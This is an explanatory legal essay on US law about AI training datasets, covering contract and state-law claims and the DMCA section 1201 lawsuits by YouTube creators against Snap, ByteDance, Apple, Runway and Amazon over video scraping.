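The leading case for enforcing contracts is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, which an appeals court in Chicago decided in 1996. ProCD had compiled telephone listings from more than 3,000 directories and sold them on disc, with a licence that limited the cheaper version to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought that version and sold access to the listings online. The court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, restricts only those who agree to it. A dataset index licensed only for research is quite similar to ProCD's disc, since it consists mostly of facts, took effort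 to compile and has little copyright protection of its own.

*X Corp. v. Bright Data* supports the opposite view. X sued Bright Data for scraping public posts and selling them, relying partly on its terms of service. In May 2024 Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, dismissed the case. X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, which carries no right to exclude others. Alsup held that X could not use state law to create a private copyright system and decide who may copy other people's posts and at what price. He later let X pursue claims about harm to its servers, which do not depend on who owns the posts. The ruling does not bind other courts because it came from a trial judge.

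An appeals court in New York had reached a similar result in 2022. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics under licence from their owners, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The court held that copyright law displaced the claim, because enforcing a promise not to copy the lyrics for profit was in substance a copyright claim by someone who didn't own the copyright.

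Flickr and YouTube would have the same difficulty as Genius and X, since users own most of what the two sites display. A site has a better chance if it sues over something other than copying, such as the load on its servers. A dataset publisher that required its users to promise research-only use could cite ProCD, at least in a court that follows it.

Claimants have also brought state-law claims that do not depend on a contract, with little success. In December 2025 a New York court dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI (*Opinion and Order*, 2025). Newspapers lost their unfair competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft earlier that year, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025).

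Displacement is no obstacle for Reyl, who owns her picture and can sue for infringement without relying on contract law.

### Why YouTube creators sued over access

Suppose Reyl also posts a video of the heron on YouTube, and a company downloads it to train a video generator. She is not a party to any contract between YouTube and the company. She could sue for infringement, but American law requires her to register the copyright first if the video is an American work, and the company would plead fair use.

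Several YouTube creators have therefore turned to section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that limit access to copyrighted works. The claim doesn't require copyright registration, and a court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each of HD-VILA-100M's 103 million clips counted as a separate act, the minimum for downloading all of them would exceed $20 billion. The clips come from more than three million videos, so the minimum would be over $600 million if each video counted as one act. Courts have not settled which count is right for a training set.

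Ted Entertainment, the company behind the h3h3 Productions channel, sued Snap in January 2026 with two golf-video creators, Matt Fisher and Golfholics. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that Snap found millions of videos through HD-VILA-100M and Panda-70M and bypassed technical measures to collect them for AI training. Microsoft and Snap released these indexes for research, so the allegation resembles Baio's charge of data laundering. The research label makes little legal difference here, because section 1201 forbids bypassing an access control whether the purpose is academic or commercial.

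The same three plaintiffs have brought similar cases against ByteDance, Apple and Amazon. Runway faces a proposed class action in New York over YouTube users' videos. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* (2026) counted more than twenty suits of this kind by May 2026, over YouTube videos and other web data.

| Defendant | Court | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Snap | Central District of California | Judge André Birotte refused to dismiss the claim on August 19, 2026 |
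| ByteDance | Northern District of California | Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on October 2, 2026 |
| Apple | Northern District of California | Judge Richard Seeborg refused on October 9, 2026 |
| Runway | A federal court in New York | A judge refused, as the legal press reported in early November 2026 |
| Amazon | Western District of Washington | Amazon filed a new motion to dismiss on July 28, 2026; no ruling appears to have followed |

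The Snap and ByteDance rulings both concern models that turn text or images into video, including ByteDance's MagicVideo (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, 2026; MediaPost, *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping*, 2026). The Apple case also concerns text-to-video models (MediaPost, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026). The court has combined Ted Entertainment's suit against Snap with a separate one by the creator Nicole Chmura, so Snap must now answer her claims too (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Chmura v. Snap*).

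The case against Amazon concerns its video model Nova Reel. Amazon first argued that the creators' allegations were "entirely speculative" because they had failed to link the company to particular datasets, as Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* reports. After the creators amended their complaint, Amazon argued in its *Defendant's Motion to Dismiss First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that they had defeated their own claim by conceding that anyone can watch the videos. The objection about datasets is a problem for creators because few companies disclose their training data. It would be less convincing from Snap, which published one of the two indexes in its case.

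### Access controls and copy controls

Congress added section 1201 in 1998. It treats measures that control access differently from measures that only control copying.

| Type of measure | Bypassing it | Supplying tools to bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Copy control | Not forbidden by section 1201 | Forbidden |

A House of Representatives committee compared bypassing an access control to breaking into a locked room to obtain a copy of a book. Someone who is lawfully in the room and copies a book has not broken in. If the copying is infringement, ordinary copyright law already forbids it, and if it is fair use, the public should be free to do it. Nvidia, which faces a similar suit by Ted Entertainment, makes the second point in its defence, according to Law360's *Ted Entertainment, Inc. et al v. Nvidia Corporation*.

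Whether YouTube's measures control access or only copying could therefore decide these cases. If they control only copying, a company that bypassed them did not break section 1201, though it may have infringed copyright. If they control access, bypassing them was unlawful even if the later training was fair use. The main measure in dispute, which the plaintiffs call a "rolling cipher", hides the address of the video file behind a frequently changing code.

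One 2026 ruling on this question concerns Udio, a music generator that record companies accused of taking songs from YouTube for training. Udio argued that YouTube's cipher was a copy control, and the record companies replied that one measure can control both access and copying. In April, Hellerstein (2026), in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, ruled that the record companies' claim was plausible and could proceed. He did not decide what kind of measure the cipher is, because the complaint did not explain well enough how it works. Udio may raise the argument again once both sides have gathered evidence. MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026) reports that in May he allowed a similar claim by independent musicians, covering both YouTube and Spotify.

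### Whether a free video can have an access control

Judge Saylor gave a fuller analysis in August, in a case against another music generator, Suno. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Saylor, 2026) let record companies add a section 1201 claim after Suno disclosed that it had downloaded audio from YouTube. The analysis began with older cases about other technologies.

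A technical barrier can count as an access control even if it lets some people through. Film studios encrypt their DVDs and give the keys only to makers of licensed players. VidAngel, a company that decrypted discs with other software, argued that it could have watched the same films on a licensed player. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California and Washington, rejected that argument in 2017 because permission to view a disc on a licensed player did not include permission to decrypt it with other software.

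A measure fails the test, however, if it blocks one route and leaves another open. Lexmark's printers checked whether a toner cartridge was genuine, but anyone who bought a printer could read its software without going through that check. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. Saylor also noted that using an authorised process without permission is not circumvention, as another court had concluded about a company that logged in with someone else's password.

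Suno argued that YouTube doesn't control access to songs, since anyone can stream them there for free. Judge Saylor replied that the price is irrelevant, because a DVD's encryption would still control access if studios gave away a player with every disc. The answer depends on whether YouTube's own player has to go through the cipher to show a video. He inferred that it does, because he had to draw reasonable inferences in the record companies' favour, but left the question for later evidence. Two days later, independent artists kept a similar claim against Suno on the same reasoning, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026).

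ByteDance argues the other side best in its *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2026). Its lawyers point out that DVD encryption scrambles the film itself, so nobody can watch it until a player decrypts it, whereas YouTube's cipher hides only the location of a file and the public sees the whole video. They compare the cipher to a lock on a cinema's projection booth, which stops the audience from taking the reel home but doesn't control access to the film.

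The two sides in the Snap case had already argued over this distinction in June. The creators wrote that watching a controlled stream does not count as "access" to the video in the legal sense, according to MLex's *YouTube creators oppose Snap motion to dismiss US copyright claims* (2026). Snap replied that the measures only make it harder to download a copy, according to MLex's *Snap files reply in support of dismissing US DMCA case* (2026).

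The statute's wording slightly favours the creators. A measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment" to reach the work. If the player can't show a video without working through the cipher, the cipher seems to meet that definition, whether it scrambles the video or its address. But ByteDance can reasonably reply that if every barrier to obtaining a streamed file is an access control, hardly any copy controls are left for streaming, and Congress's distinction between the two loses most of its purpose there.

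YouTube's other measures are weaker candidates for access controls. Some, such as puzzles that test whether a visitor is human, appear only when traffic looks suspicious. ByteDance argues that a measure most viewers never meet cannot be a normal condition of access. One New York court took a broader view of such barriers in July 2026, when it held that SearchGuard, a system Google uses against automated searches, is an access control, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026).

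A request not to scrape a site is not enough to count as an access control. Ziff Davis also claimed that OpenAI circumvented such a control by ignoring robots.txt. The court dismissed that claim too and compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). In Europe, the same file may be a valid opt-out from commercial data mining.

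Most image datasets therefore raise no serious issue under section 1201. The Shutterstock previews in WebVid and the Flickr pictures in COCO were ordinary files at fixed addresses, so a program could request them without bypassing any protection. The risk is greatest for indexes of streamed video, such as HD-VILA-100M and Panda-70M, and for pictures behind a login.

### What the refusals to dismiss establish

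A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume the allegations are true, so the rulings against Snap, ByteDance, Apple and Runway do not establish that any of these companies downloaded the creators' videos or bypassed anything. They also do not settle whether YouTube's measures are access controls. Saylor wrote that it was not yet clear how the download software works, and that it might use an authorised process, bypass the measure or do something in between.

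The rulings show that free viewing on YouTube doesn't automatically defeat a section 1201 claim. Several defendants had mainly hoped that it would, and Apple had argued that the creators were suing under the wrong part of the law, according to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*. The companies now have to hand over evidence, which may reveal what they downloaded and how. A company may prefer to settle rather than disclose this, especially when the possible damages run to billions of dollars. But the creators still need a court's permission to sue on behalf of a class, and each class member's video would have to be among those downloaded.

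ByteDance also disputed that the creators were harmed, arguing that they lost no views because a machine collecting training data would not have watched their advertisements. It added that YouTube, not the creators, owns and operates the protections, so letting creators sue would make everyone who posts online an enforcer of a platform's security. Corley still found that the creators had plausibly alleged harm and the circumvention of at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. "At least some" suggests that the claim may be stronger for the cipher than for protections that few viewers encounter.

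Runway's case is known only from a brief report, Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*, which describes the allegations as sufficient at this point. The case may depend on an older appeal by Yout, a service for saving YouTube videos, which asked a Connecticut court to declare the service lawful and lost in 2022. The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind the federal courts in New York, heard the appeal in February 2024, according to Law360's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc*, and had not decided it when Hellerstein ruled in the Udio case. A decision that the cipher is only a copy control would probably end the claims against Udio and Runway. The California judges could still disagree, because they are bound by the Ninth Circuit's decisions, not the Second Circuit's.

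### Whether fair use could be a defence

Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, which the creators have not alleged. ByteDance complains that they chose their claim to deny it a defence that is "critical in AI copyright litigation".

Section 1201 states that it does not affect defences to infringement, "including fair use". Defendants can cite this as a sign that Congress wanted to protect fair use, but the sentence refers to infringement, not circumvention. The Second Circuit read it that way in a 2001 case about DVDs, holding that section 1201 concerns getting past the barrier, not what someone does with the work afterwards. The record companies' brief against Udio, *Record co response to Udio motion to dismiss* (2025), also argues that the purpose of circumvention is immaterial. The companies deny that this eliminates fair use, presumably because someone who obtains the work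 without circumvention can still rely on it.

Companies have a better argument in courts that require a link between circumvention and infringement. A federal appeals court adopted that requirement in 2004, in a dispute over garage door remote controls. If training is fair use, there may be no infringement to link the circumvention to, so the claim could fail. The Ninth Circuit rejected the requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* in 2010, but left open whether fair use might be a separate defence. Snap, ByteDance, Apple and Amazon can therefore argue that it is, though they have no binding decision in their favour. Loeb & Loeb report that the court in the Reddit case avoided the disagreement by finding that the facts met the requirement.

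Congress also sought to protect legitimate uses by letting the Librarian of Congress exempt certain kinds of circumvention every three years. One exemption lets researchers at non-profit universities bypass access controls on films for text and data mining, but only on copies such as discs and purchased downloads, and under security conditions. It does not cover companies, and because it excludes streamed videos, a university that trains on Panda-70M could not rely on it either.

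Section 1201 does not apply to the use of a work after circumvention, as a federal appeals court held in a 2010 case that ByteDance cites. A company that trains on the 55 million clips in LAION's open collection, without downloading anything from YouTube itself, has therefore probably not circumvented a measure. It has still copied the videos, so their owners can sue for infringement, and the company can plead fair use.
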